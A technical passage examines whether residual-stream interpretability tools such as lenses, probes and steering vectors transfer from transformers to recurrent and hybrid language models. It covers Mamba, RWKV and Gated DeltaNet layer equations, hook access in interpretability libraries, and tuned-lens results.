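# The residual stream as the shared basis for interpretability tools in transformer, recurrent and hybrid language models

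## The residual stream and the claim that tools built on it carry over

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Interpretability researchers examine the network's intermediate values to explain or change its output. They developed most of their methods on the transformer, a design distinguished by a component called attention. In 2025 and 2026, several large developers released hybrid models, in which recurrent layers replace most attention layers. These models usually keep the transformer's residual stream, and many interpretability tools work on that part alone, so some researchers expect the tools to carry over to them.

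### How a language model runs

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. From then on the model holds one vector for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds the update back:

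x_next = x + F(x)

Here x is the vector before the layer and F(x) is the layer's output. The vector keeps the same number of entries throughout, and after the last layer it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. This running sum is the residual stream. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The model converts the scores to probabilities, emits a token, and repeats the process with that token appended. Prefill is the processing of the prompt, and decoding is the token-by-token generation that follows.

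Two kinds of layer add to the residual stream. An MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. In many recent models, this block is a mixture of experts (MoE), a large set of small MLPs from which a router picks a few for each token. Only mixing layers move information between positions. The model usually adds the mixing layer's output to the stream first, then computes the MLP block's output from the result and adds that too (Steifer, 2026, *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*).

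Attention is the mixing layer of the transformer. For every token, it computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. To avoid recomputing old keys and values, the model stores them in a KV cache, which grows with every token. A recurrent mixing layer instead keeps a recurrent state of fixed size, which it updates at each token and reads to produce its output. Gates, which are numbers computed from the input, control how much of the state to keep and how much to write.

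Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, compared the memory that models with a billion parameters need for a context of about 8,000 tokens. The transformer needed a cache of 256 MiB, while Mamba, a recurrent design from the state-space family, needed 13.4 MiB. However, Mamba gives up exact recall of long texts, because its fixed-size state cannot store every token separately.

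Hybrid models combine attention and recurrent layers to try to get the benefits of both. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) compares a 28-layer model that uses attention in every layer with a version that keeps attention in one layer out of four and uses a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet in the rest. The hybrid averaged 53.81% on nine benchmarks, compared with 49.87% for the attention-only model, and scored higher on eight of them.

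Steifer shows more clearly what each kind of layer contributes. In his task, a model reads a string of n bits and must then output a requested bit, flipped if the string contains an odd number of ones. A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer immediately, because the recurrent layer tracks whether the number of ones is odd or even and the attention layers retrieve the requested bit. A model with only attention layers must first write intermediate tokens, and the number it needs grows polynomially with the input length. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers fails unless its state can hold at least n − 1 bits, however many intermediate tokens it writes. The proofs assume that the model stores numbers at a fixed precision.

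### Why so many tools act on the running sum

A course page from the Bau Lab credits Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing the idea of the residual stream. The additive connection is older and comes from image classifiers.

The residual stream is a convenient place to inspect a model. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, and the unembedding takes its input only from the stream. The stream vector has the same length at every depth, so the same software can work on all layers. Because layers change the stream by adding to it, an experimenter can intervene by adding a vector of their own.

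Four groups of tools rely on the residual stream. A lens translates a vector from the middle of the model into vocabulary items, as if the model had stopped there. A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether some fact, such as the truth of a statement, can be read from the vector. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. A steering vector is a direction the experimenter adds to the stream to change the model's behaviour.

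### The claim and the argument for it

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) argues that these tools do not need attention, and makes the argument for the lens (RNN stands for recurrent neural network). If x is the residual vector somewhere in the middle of the model, the vector that reaches the end equals x plus the outputs of all the later layers. The simplest lens, the logit lens, sets those later outputs to zero and sends x through the final normalisation and the unembedding. The tuned lens first applies a learned linear correction to x, one for each layer, trained so that the prediction at that depth comes close to the model's final one. Neither procedure depends on how a layer computes its output.

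The reasoning behind the lens depends on where the model normalises, that is, rescales a vector to a standard size. Nearly all recent transformers normalise the copy of the stream vector x that a layer reads and leave the stream itself unchanged. The original 2017 transformer normalised after adding each layer's output to the stream. This rescaled the whole sum, so the final vector was no longer x plus the later outputs. Paulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether the reasoning holds for that older arrangement.

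The claim is that any method that reads or changes only residual vectors, with or without the unembedding, is well defined for any model whose layers add their outputs to a single stream and normalise only what they read. The type of mixing layer does not matter. The claim also covers probes and steering vectors, since probes only read residual vectors and steering only adds to them. It does not cover methods that use attention weights or trace an effect through the inside of a mixing layer.

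Paulo and colleagues tested steering, the tuned lens and probes on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that the tools "largely work 'out-of-the-box'", with results similar but not identical to those on transformers. This supports the claim, but the tests did not cover hybrids, the models that now matter most. The researchers excluded the one hybrid they considered, StripedHyena, because its attention blocks put it outside their definition of a recurrent network. They also did not test methods for finding circuits, the chains of components that carry out a particular task.

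### The case against

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in their long survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They point out that researchers built many of the standard techniques specifically for the residual streams, MLPs and attention of transformers. In their view, recurrent models raise questions that did not arise in studies of transformers: how the state stores and updates information, whether it fits in more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, as transformer vectors appear to do, and how to trace a cause through a long series of state updates.

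The survey makes a weaker claim about recurrent models than this may suggest. Its bluntest statement, that many techniques do not directly apply, is about diffusion models, which fill in several tokens at a time by repeated denoising. For Mamba and RWKV, Barez and colleagues acknowledge that others have adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses, knowledge editing and circuit analysis "with varying success".

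They also raise a difficulty with mixture-of-experts layers. Replacing a vector at one layer may cause routers in later layers to pick different experts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the replacement from the effect of the rerouting. Most large hybrids have this problem because they use such layers, though it is unrelated to recurrence.

Much of this is compatible with the argument from the residual stream, since a lens needs a stream and recurrent models have one. The disagreement is over how much an analyst can explain from the stream when part of the computation happens outside it. This is partly true of transformers too, since they keep keys and values in a cache. But each cached key and value comes from the residual vector of one identifiable token, and the attention weights record how strongly a later position drew on it. A recurrent layer blends the contributions of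 all earlier tokens into a single state without computing such weights.

### Hybrid models in current use

Outside researchers can examine the insides of a model only if they can download its weights, and several of the largest downloadable models are now hybrids. Layer counts for the Qwen3.5 series, from February 2026, come from Qwen's model cards for the 9-billion-parameter model, the 35-billion-parameter model and the flagship. LMSYS (2026), the group that publishes the SGLang inference software, gives the counts for the much larger Qwen3.8. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* and Kimi's model card for Kimi K3 cover a second Chinese family, whose recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention, refines Gated DeltaNet. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives an exact count for the smallest of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models.

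| Model | Recurrent mixing layers | Attention layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 Gated DeltaNet | 8 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 30 Gated DeltaNet | 10 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 69 Gated DeltaNet | 23 | LMSYS |
| Kimi Linear | 3 in every 4 | 1 in every 4 | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K3 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 | Kimi |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 | *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* |

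Developers count layers differently. In its tables, Qwen counts a mixing layer and the MLP or MoE block after it as one layer, so the 40 layers of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B make 80 additions to the stream. NVIDIA counts each block separately, so 23 of the 52 layers in Nemotron 3 Nano are MoE layers with no mixing. The larger Nemotron models follow the same general plan, with 88 layers in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and 108 in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

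Hybrid models are attractive mainly for their speed. NVIDIA measured Nemotron 3 Ultra's throughput at 5.9 times that of GLM-5.1 on 8,000-token prompts with 64,000-token answers, but only 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is also a hybrid.

All the models in the table alternate whole layers. Bae and colleagues also describe hybrids such as Falcon-H1 that run attention and a recurrence in parallel within one layer and then merge the results. A tool that reads only the residual stream gets the merged output of such a layer and cannot separate attention's contribution from the recurrence's.

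Some of the newest hybrids do not keep a single running sum, which matters more for the claim than the choice of mixing layer. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* documents one such model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which widens the residual stream to four branches and reads them through a gate. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) presents the model as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture, so the change may well spread. Kimi K3 uses what its developer calls Attention Residuals. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes these as connections across layers weighted by an attention score. Yandex adopted them too in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a hybrid from November 2026. For these models, the equation x_next = x + F(x) no longer describes the whole path, and the argument for the lens does not apply as it stands.

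### Three senses of transfer

People who say that a tool "transfers" to a new kind of model may mean different things, and evidence that it transfers in one sense can be weak evidence that it transfers in another.

The least demanding version of the claim is that the code runs, meaning that the tool finds a vector of the expected length in the expected place and returns an output. Even this can fail if the software was written for layers that each contain an attention part and an MLP part, because a Nemotron layer has only one block. Such problems are mostly routine to fix.

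Showing that a tool's result means the same thing as in a transformer is harder than getting the tool to run. When Paulo and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Mamba, the earliest layers decoded to the input tokens instead of a guess at the next one. This happened because these Mamba models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a choice unrelated to recurrence that changes how the early layers should be interpreted. To catch such effects, experimenters need a comparison model that differs as little as possible apart from the mixing layer. For their steering and probing experiments, Paulo and colleagues used BTLM-3b-8k, a transformer trained on the same text collection as one of the Mamba models.

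The most demanding sense is completeness, which requires that the tool miss no more of the computation than it would in a transformer. In Steifer's construction, the recurrent layer tracks parity in its state, updating it at every bit, and then writes the answer into the stream. Someone who reads the stream at the last position will find the answer, correctly labelled, but learn nothing about the updates that produced it. A lens or probe can therefore pass every test of meaning without answering the questions that Barez and colleagues ask about the state.

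## Listing what a model shares with a transformer and what it adds

Before applying an interpretability tool to an unfamiliar model, a researcher needs to know which parts of the model add to the residual stream and which carry information from one token to the next. Transformers, recurrent models and hybrids usually share the embedding table, the residual stream and the unembedding. They differ mostly in their mixing layers, though some recurrent models also lack separate MLP blocks.

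### A Mamba layer

Mamba-1, the first version of Mamba, repeats a single kind of layer. *Mamba Lens*, a software library for inspecting Mamba models, documents the code for every step. The sizes below are for the 370-million-parameter model, which has 48 layers and a residual vector x_t of 1,024 entries at each position t.

1. n_t = RMSNorm(x_t). The layer normalises a copy of the residual vector.
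2. p_t = W_in n_t and z_t = W_skip n_t. Two learned matrices widen the copy to 2,048 entries, or channels. The vector p_t carries the content, and z_t later serves as the output gate.
3. u_t = SiLU(conv(p_{t−3}, …, p_t)). For each channel, a short convolution takes a weighted sum of the values at the last four positions. The function SiLU(a) = a × sigmoid(a) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.
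4. Δ_t = softplus(W_Δ u_t + b_Δ), B_t = W_B u_t and C_t = W_C u_t. Here Δ_t is a step size for each channel, which softplus(a) = log(1 + e^a) keeps positive. B_t and C_t have 16 entries each and control writing to the state and reading from it.
5. h_{t,e} = exp(Δ_{t,e} A_e) ⊙ h_{t−1,e} + Δ_{t,e} u_{t,e} B_t. This is the recurrence. The vector h_{t,e} is the state of channel e and has 16 entries, A_e holds 16 learned negative numbers, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.
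6. y_{t,e} = C_t · h_{t,e} + D_e u_{t,e}. The layer reads one number per channel from the state and adds the current input, scaled by a learned constant D_e.
7. x_t ← x_t + W_out (y_t ⊙ SiLU(z_t)). The gate scales the result, and a last matrix brings it back to 1,024 entries and adds it to the stream.

Danielle and Paulo explain in their derivation of these equations why A is negative. Because the step size Δ is positive, a negative A keeps the factor exp(ΔA) between 0 and 1, which prevents the state from growing exponentially over a long text. A larger Δ makes the layer keep less of the old state and add more of the new input, so a single number per channel controls both.

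Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* that only the convolution and the recurrence in a Mamba layer move information between positions. To cut the connection between tokens, a researcher therefore has to block two routes, compared with one in an attention layer.

### Gated DeltaNet and its relatives

Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen hybrids, uses its state as a small memory of keys and values. The layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own state. For one head, let q_t, k_t and v_t be the query, key and value that the layer computes at position t. The state S_t is a matrix with one row for each entry of the key and one column for each entry of the value. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, give the update and the output as

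S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

where I is the identity matrix and ᵀ marks a transpose. Both gates are single numbers. The decay gate α_t fades the whole memory, while the write gate β_t sets how far the new value replaces the old one under the same key.

Suppose a key of length one currently returns 4, and the layer writes 10 under it with α_t = 0.9. If β_t = 1, the key then returns 10. If β_t = 0.5, it returns 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.8. Values under keys perpendicular to this one only fade by 10%. Mamba-2 has a decay gate but no erase step, so it would add the new value to the faded old one and return 0.9 × 4 + 10 = 13.6.

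Hatamizadeh and colleagues write several related layers in the same notation. In the table, D_t is a diagonal matrix with one decay number for each entry of the key.

| Layer | State update | Gates on the state, per head |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ | None |
| Mamba-2 | S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ | One decay number |
| DeltaNet | S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ | One write number |
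| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ | One decay number, one write number |
| Kimi Delta Attention | S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) D_t S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ | A decay vector, one write number |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | S_t = (I − k_t (b_t ⊙ k_t)ᵀ) D_t S_{t−1} + k_t (w_t ⊙ v_t)ᵀ | A decay vector, an erase vector b_t, a write vector w_t |

The gates matter for interpretability because the model computes their values from the input, and a researcher may need to record them. In Gated DeltaNet, two numbers per head and token describe how the layer updated its memory, while Gated DeltaNet-2 requires three vectors.

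The rest of a Gated DeltaNet layer resembles a Mamba layer. The steps appear in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_delta_net module*, part of the documentation of an interpretability library. The layer projects its input to queries, keys and values and passes each through a short convolution. It computes the write gate as β_t = sigmoid(w_β · n_t) and the decay gate as α_t = exp(g_t), where n_t is the normalised copy of the residual vector, w_β is a learned vector and g_t is a negative number that also depends on the input. After reading o_t from the state, it normalises and gates the result and adds it to the stream:

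x_t ← x_t + W_out (RMSNorm(o_t) ⊙ SiLU(z_t))

As in Mamba, z_t is a separate projection of the input, and W_out maps the joined outputs of all heads back to the width of the stream.

### An RWKV layer

RWKV alternates two blocks, time mixing and channel mixing, and each adds its output to the stream. Version 4 has the simplest equations. Both blocks start with a token shift, which blends the current token's normalised vector with the previous token's. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a blog post on the third version of Mamba, counts this shift among the earliest forms of the short convolution. For time mixing, the first step is

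r_t = W_r (μ_r ⊙ n_t + (1 − μ_r) ⊙ n_{t−1})

where μ_r is a learned vector of blending weights. The block computes k_t and v_t in the same way, with their own matrices and weights. It then updates two state vectors, a_t and b_t:

a_t = e^(−w) ⊙ a_{t−1} + e^(k_t) ⊙ v_t

b_t = e^(−w) ⊙ b_{t−1} + e^(k_t)

o_t = (a_{t−1} + e^(u + k_t) ⊙ v_t) / (b_{t−1} + e^(u + k_t))

x_t ← x_t + W_o (sigmoid(r_t) ⊙ o_t)

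The exponentials and the division apply to each entry separately. The vector a_t is a running total of past values, weighted by the exponentials of their keys, and b_t is the running total of the weights. Their ratio is a weighted average of values, as in attention, but each past token's weight depends on its key and its distance from the current token, not on a query. The learned vector w sets how fast the weights of past tokens decay in each channel, and u adjusts the weight of the current token.

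Channel mixing is RWKV's counterpart of the MLP block:

x_t ← x_t + sigmoid(r′_t) ⊙ W′_v (max(0, k′_t))²

RWKV's channel-mixing block computes r′_t and k′_t from its own token shift. Unlike an MLP, it therefore also reads the previous position, so a researcher cannot treat it as purely local. Later versions of RWKV store a matrix for each head instead of two vectors, but they keep both the time-mixing and channel-mixing blocks.

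### Which models have separate MLP blocks

The description of recurrent models as transformers with a different mixing layer fits most hybrids well. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures` package lists an ordinary MLP block for the dense Qwen3.5 models and a mixture of experts for Qwen3-Next. IBM's Granite hybrids have a mixture of experts and a shared MLP in every layer, whether the layer mixes tokens with attention or Mamba-2.

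The description does not fit pure Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models. The seven steps above are the entire Mamba-1 layer, with no MLP block after them. The widening to 2,048 channels, the SiLU functions and the output gate serve some of the purposes of an MLP, but the layer applies them together with the recurrence and makes a single addition to the stream. The 48 layers of the 370-million-parameter model make 48 additions, as many as 24 transformer layers. A researcher can measure what each layer contributes, but cannot divide that contribution between a mixing layer and an MLP block.

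*Mamba-3 Part 1* reports that the model brings back separate MLP layers, interleaved with the recurrent layers as they are with attention layers in transformers. The model also drops the short convolution, which made performance slightly worse when added back. However, the new recurrence has a similar effect, because each state update writes a term from the previous token as well as one from the current token. To adapt an experiment that blocks the convolution in Mamba-1, researchers would have to change the recurrence itself in Mamba-3.

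Attention layers in hybrids can differ from the standard ones too. In Qwen3-Next, the query matrix produces a gate along with the query, and TransformerLens has to extract the query half before analysing the weights.

| Part | Transformer | Pure Mamba-1 | RWKV-4 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions to the stream per layer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate MLP | Yes | No | Channel mixing, which also reads the previous token | Yes, dense or mixture of experts |
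| Routes between tokens | Attention | Convolution, recurrence | Token shift, recurrence | Attention in one layer of four, convolution and recurrence in the others |
| Memory of earlier tokens | Keys and values of every token | State, last three convolution inputs | State, previous token's vectors | Keys and values in attention layers, state and recent convolution inputs in the others |

The inventory should also record whether the model keeps a single running sum, since a few of the newest hybrids do not.

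### What the residual vectors determine

Given a model's weights, the residual vectors after layer 10, for example, at every position of a prompt determine everything that the later layers compute on that prompt. In the code that *Mamba Lens* documents, a layer passes only the residual vectors to the next layer, and each recurrent state starts at zero. Layer 11 therefore computes its convolutions, gates and states from the layer 10 vectors alone, layer 12 computes its own from layer 11's output, and so on up to the unembedding. The same is true of attention layers, which compute their keys and values from the vectors they receive.

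If the software resumes from a saved state instead of starting at zero, the researcher needs that state as well as the recorded vectors. The vectors also don't show how layers 1 to 10 will process the next token, because those layers will use their own states.

The vector at a single position determines much less. Layer 11 computes its output at position 50 from both the vector there and the state left by positions 1 to 49, so the vector at position 50 after layer 10 is not enough to determine the model's prediction at that position or later ones. It also does not determine what position 51 receives from layer 10, because layer 10 passes its state forward internally and adds only an output computed from that state to the residual stream.

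A reading of the residual stream leaves out much of a recurrent layer's state. In the 370-million-parameter Mamba, each layer's state holds 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 numbers, 32 times as many as the residual vector. At each token, the layer combines the 16 numbers in each channel into one, so many different states could give the same output at that token and different outputs at the next.

A transformer's residual vector at one position is incomplete too, since attention also reads from the cache. But each cache entry belongs to one known position, even though lower layers may have already added information about earlier tokens to the vector it is computed from. If a researcher replaces the vector at position 20 just before an attention layer, only that position's key and value change in that layer's cache.

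The same replacement before a recurrent layer changes the state at position 20 and, in general, at every later position. In Mamba-1, it also affects what the next three tokens write to the state, through the convolution. In Gated DeltaNet, a different key at position 20 erases different parts of the older memory. Researchers can still calculate how much each token contributed to a state.

### A small example of a closed gate

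A recurrent layer can pass information between tokens without that information appearing in the layer's output. Suppose the layer's state is a single number, s_t = 0.9 s_{t−1} + x_t, where x_t is the input, and its output is the state multiplied by a gate.

| Token | Input | State | Gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 7.29 | 1 | 7.29 |

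The layer's output is zero for the first three tokens and 7.29 at the fourth. If the layer adds its output to a stream that contains only the input, the values in the stream after the layer are 10, 0, 0 and 7.29. A lens or probe applied there detects nothing at token 2 or 3, although the state holds 9 and then 8.1. It detects the 10 at token 1 because the stream keeps the layer's input.

The effect of an intervention depends on where the researcher makes it. Deleting the 10 from the stream before the layer reduces the output at token 4 to zero, but deleting it after the layer leaves that output unchanged because the state already contains the 10. Setting the state to zero after token 3 also reduces the output to zero, but it requires access to the state. In this example, a researcher who removed information from the stream after the layer and saw it return three tokens later might wrongly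 conclude that the removal had failed.

If the second input is 3 instead of 0, the state after two tokens is 0.9 × 10 + 3 = 12, which blends the two inputs. Inputs of 0 and 12 would give the same state, so the layer's later outputs could not depend on which pair it had received. A cache would hold the two inputs as separate entries.

Attention can also leave a token unused for a while and use it later, so the delay is not unique to recurrence. With attention, however, the cache and the weights at token 4 would show where the 7.29 came from.

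Gates in real layers are rarely exactly zero, but they can come close. For example, SiLU(−5) is about −0.03. Stored information can also be missing from a layer's output when the gate is open. In Gated DeltaNet, the output is S_tᵀ q_t, so a value stored under one key contributes nothing when the query is perpendicular to that key. The toy example is therefore a simplified case of ordinary selective reading. It shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs in trained models, which has to be measured.

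### Which software gives access to the state

Interpretability libraries provide hook points, which are named places in a model's code where a researcher can attach a function to record or replace a value. *Mamba Lens* has one for nearly every step of a Mamba-1 layer. Editing the value at `hook_resid_pre` changes the residual stream before a layer, which also affects everything downstream. Editing the value at `hook_layer_input` changes a copy of the stream that only that layer reads. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used this second hook to alter a single layer's input.

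*Mamba Lens* also exposes the state itself. Its default code processes tokens in a loop, and `hook_h.{position}` gives a layer's state after each token. Researchers can replace the state at one position and change everything that follows from it, as the toy example requires. The documentation includes a script that does this for every layer and position of the 370-million-parameter model, using states from a second prompt with a name changed.

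The loop is slow, so the library also offers fused kernels, which are faster GPU programs that carry out several steps and return only the final result. Hooks can't access the intermediate values inside a fused kernel, so turning on `fast_ssm` disables the hooks for the state, the decay factors and the output of the recurrence. Turning on `fast_conv` disables the hook on the convolution's raw output, because its kernel combines the convolution with the SiLU function.

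Some fast methods do not compute the state after every token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe how efficient linear recurrent layers split a text into chunks during training. The layer carries a state from one chunk to the next, but handles all interactions within a chunk through large matrix multiplications. Storing the state after every token would also take a lot of memory. For a 1,000-token prompt, the 370-million-parameter Mamba would need about 1.6 billion numbers for its states, compared with 49 million for the residual vectors of all 48 layers.

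TransformerLens supports far more models but gives less access to recurrent layers. Earlier versions rewrote each supported model in the library's own code. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, April 2026) announced that the library now wraps the original model code from Hugging Face, the main public source of open models, and attaches hooks to it. The release supports 48 architectures, including two Mamba versions and several hybrids. Larson, the library's primary maintainer, calls the support for recurrent and hybrid models "rough, proof-of-concept implementations".

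Wrapping the original code makes models easier to add, but hooks can reach only the values that code exposes, unless the library rewrites the relevant part. The Mamba wrappers don't rewrite the recurrence. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* describes these wrappers as "opaque" and lists hooks on the projections, the convolution and the layer's output, but none on the recurrent state. The residual stream before and after each Mamba layer is still available under the usual names.

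For Gated DeltaNet, TransformerLens rewrites the steps around the recurrence, which exposes more intermediate values. During prefill, a researcher can record the queries, keys and values, both gates and the output of the recurrence, but the state still has no hook. During decoding, the library returns to the original code, and only the hooks on the mixing layer's input and output work.

| Software and layer | Inside the mixing layer | State |
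|---|---|---|
| *Mamba Lens*, Mamba-1, default code | Every step | At every position |
| *Mamba Lens*, Mamba-1, fast recurrence | Projections and some gate inputs | No |
| TransformerLens, Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 | Projections, and the convolution during prefill | No hook listed |
| TransformerLens, Gated DeltaNet, prefill | Queries, keys, values, gates, output of the recurrence | No hook listed |
| TransformerLens, Gated DeltaNet, decoding | Input and output only | No hook listed |

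All of these options are enough for a lens, a probe or a steering vector on the residual stream, but studying the state of a Qwen3.5 model takes more work. One way is to rebuild the state from the prefill hooks, by putting the recorded keys, values and gates into the update equation. The keys need to be rescaled to length one first, because the kernel does this after the hook. The equation should come from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, since the version in TransformerLens' documentation leaves out the erase term. In the earlier example, with β_t = 1, that version would return 13.6 instead of the correct value, 10.

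Rebuilding the state lets a researcher read it but not change it during the run. To change it, a researcher can feed the model one token at a time and edit the stored state between tokens, though this is slower than processing the whole prompt at once. The software has to store the state to continue a text. For OLMo Hybrid, a model from the research institute Ai2 that also uses Gated DeltaNet, *New Model additions* describes a cache that holds both the attention layers' keys and values and the recurrent states.

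Access may have improved since the April release. According to commit notes on GitCode, which mirrors the TransformerLens code, contributors added an optional "eager" scan for Mamba-1 and, later, an adapter for the mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3.5. The adapter exactly matched the original's vocabulary scores on a tiny test model, but the contributors had not yet checked it on the 35-billion-parameter model, which needed larger hardware.

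## Reading predictions and knowledge with lenses and probes

Current software gives enough access to run lenses and probes on recurrent and hybrid models, so the main question is whether the results mean the same thing as they do in a transformer.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Let x_ℓ be the residual vector at one token position before layer ℓ, in a model with L layers, and let F_ℓ be that layer's output. The final vocabulary scores at that position are

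scores = W_U Norm(x_ℓ + F_ℓ + F_{ℓ+1} + … + F_L)

where W_U is the unembedding and Norm is the final normalisation. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out all the F terms:

LogitLens(x_ℓ) = W_U Norm(x_ℓ)

Only the step from the first formula to the second requires the residual form, because x_ℓ must be a term in the final sum. The derivation does not depend on attention, whose outputs are among the F terms that the lens drops.

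Dropping the F terms gives a sensible reading only if the middle layers store a concept in the same direction that represents it at the output. Suppose the stream has two entries, and the unembedding scores "Paris" by the first and "Rome" by the second. A model might store a preference for Paris as (0, 2) in a middle layer, and later layers might add (2, −2) to give (2, 0). The logit lens would decode the middle vector as "Rome".

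Such failures also occur in ordinary transformers. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), earlier work found that the logit lens is biased towards some tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on the transformers BLOOM and OPT. A bad reading from a recurrent model is therefore weak evidence that recurrence caused the problem.

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for changes of direction between layers. Its learned correction, called a translator, consists of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

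TunedLens_ℓ(x_ℓ) = W_U Norm(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ)

In the example above, a matrix that swaps the two entries would recover "Paris". To train the translators, a researcher runs the model on ordinary text and records the residual vectors and the final next-token probabilities p. Training then adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between p and the lens's probabilities q, which is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the vocabulary. The model's weights stay fixed. The gradients pass through the unembedding, the final normalisation and the translator, but not through any mixing layer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses about 65 million tokens for a model of 8 or 9 billion parameters.

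A tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, so it cannot learn facts that the model never computes. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) makes this point about an experiment with artificial sequences whose true next-token probabilities were known. Lens readings from early and middle layers came closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output did, so a middle-layer reading that disagrees with the output is not always an unfinished version of it. However, the translator can perform a linear step that the model itself performs only in a later layer, so a readable prediction at layer 10 does not prove that the model had formed it by then.

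### Tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and for the 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4. They used part of the validation set of the Pile, the text collection all these models were trained on. They scored the lenses by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is, where 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens.

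The results followed the pattern Belrose and colleagues had found in transformers. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. The conference version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), plots Mamba 1.4B and RWKV 1.5B beside Pythia 1.4B, a transformer of similar size.

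At every size, Mamba's tuned lens had a higher perplexity than the other models' lenses at the same fraction of the depth. With the logit lens, Mamba did much worse than RWKV in the early layers and about equally well in the later ones. Someone comparing only Mamba and Pythia could be misled into concluding that recurrent layers form their predictions later than attention layers.

RWKV is also recurrent, so recurrence alone does not explain the difference. Paulo and colleagues attribute it to Mamba's shared embedding and unembedding matrix. In an early layer, the residual vector is still close to e, the embedding of the current token. The unembedding scores each vocabulary item v by taking the dot product of this vector with the item's embedding e_v, and e_v · e tends to be largest when v is the current token. At the word "like", for example, the lens therefore predicts "like" again. Text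 rarely repeats a word immediately, so the lens predicts the next token poorly and its perplexity is high.

Paulo and colleagues hypothesize that this explains the tuned lens results. A direct test would compare two versions of the same model, one with a shared matrix and one with separate matrices. Until someone runs that test, researchers should check whether a model shares the matrix before they compare early layers across architectures.

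### Lenses on hybrid models

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) cut Qwen3.5-9B off after a given layer and decoded the vector at that point, which amounts to applying a logit lens. Each prompt listed eight key-value pairs, such as mango=wood, and the model had to give the value of one key. They counted the highest-scoring of the eight values as the answer and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and the full model scored 1.

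Retrieval stayed at 0 through layer 18, although four of those layers were attention layers. It jumped to 0.67 at layer 19, the fifth attention layer, and reached 0.94 after 24 of the 32 layers. Accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge and common sense grew gradually and reached only 0.47 of its full value after 24 layers.

The jump most likely occurs because the answer is absent from the last position until attention at layer 19 copies it there. If so, a tuned lens could not recover it earlier, because the translator receives only the vector at that position. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the output of recurrent layers 16 to 18 at the last position with the output from a prompt about another key, the full model gave the other key's value in 99% of cases. These layers had therefore specified in the stream which entry to fetch before layer 19, but a lens that compares answer words could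 not show this.

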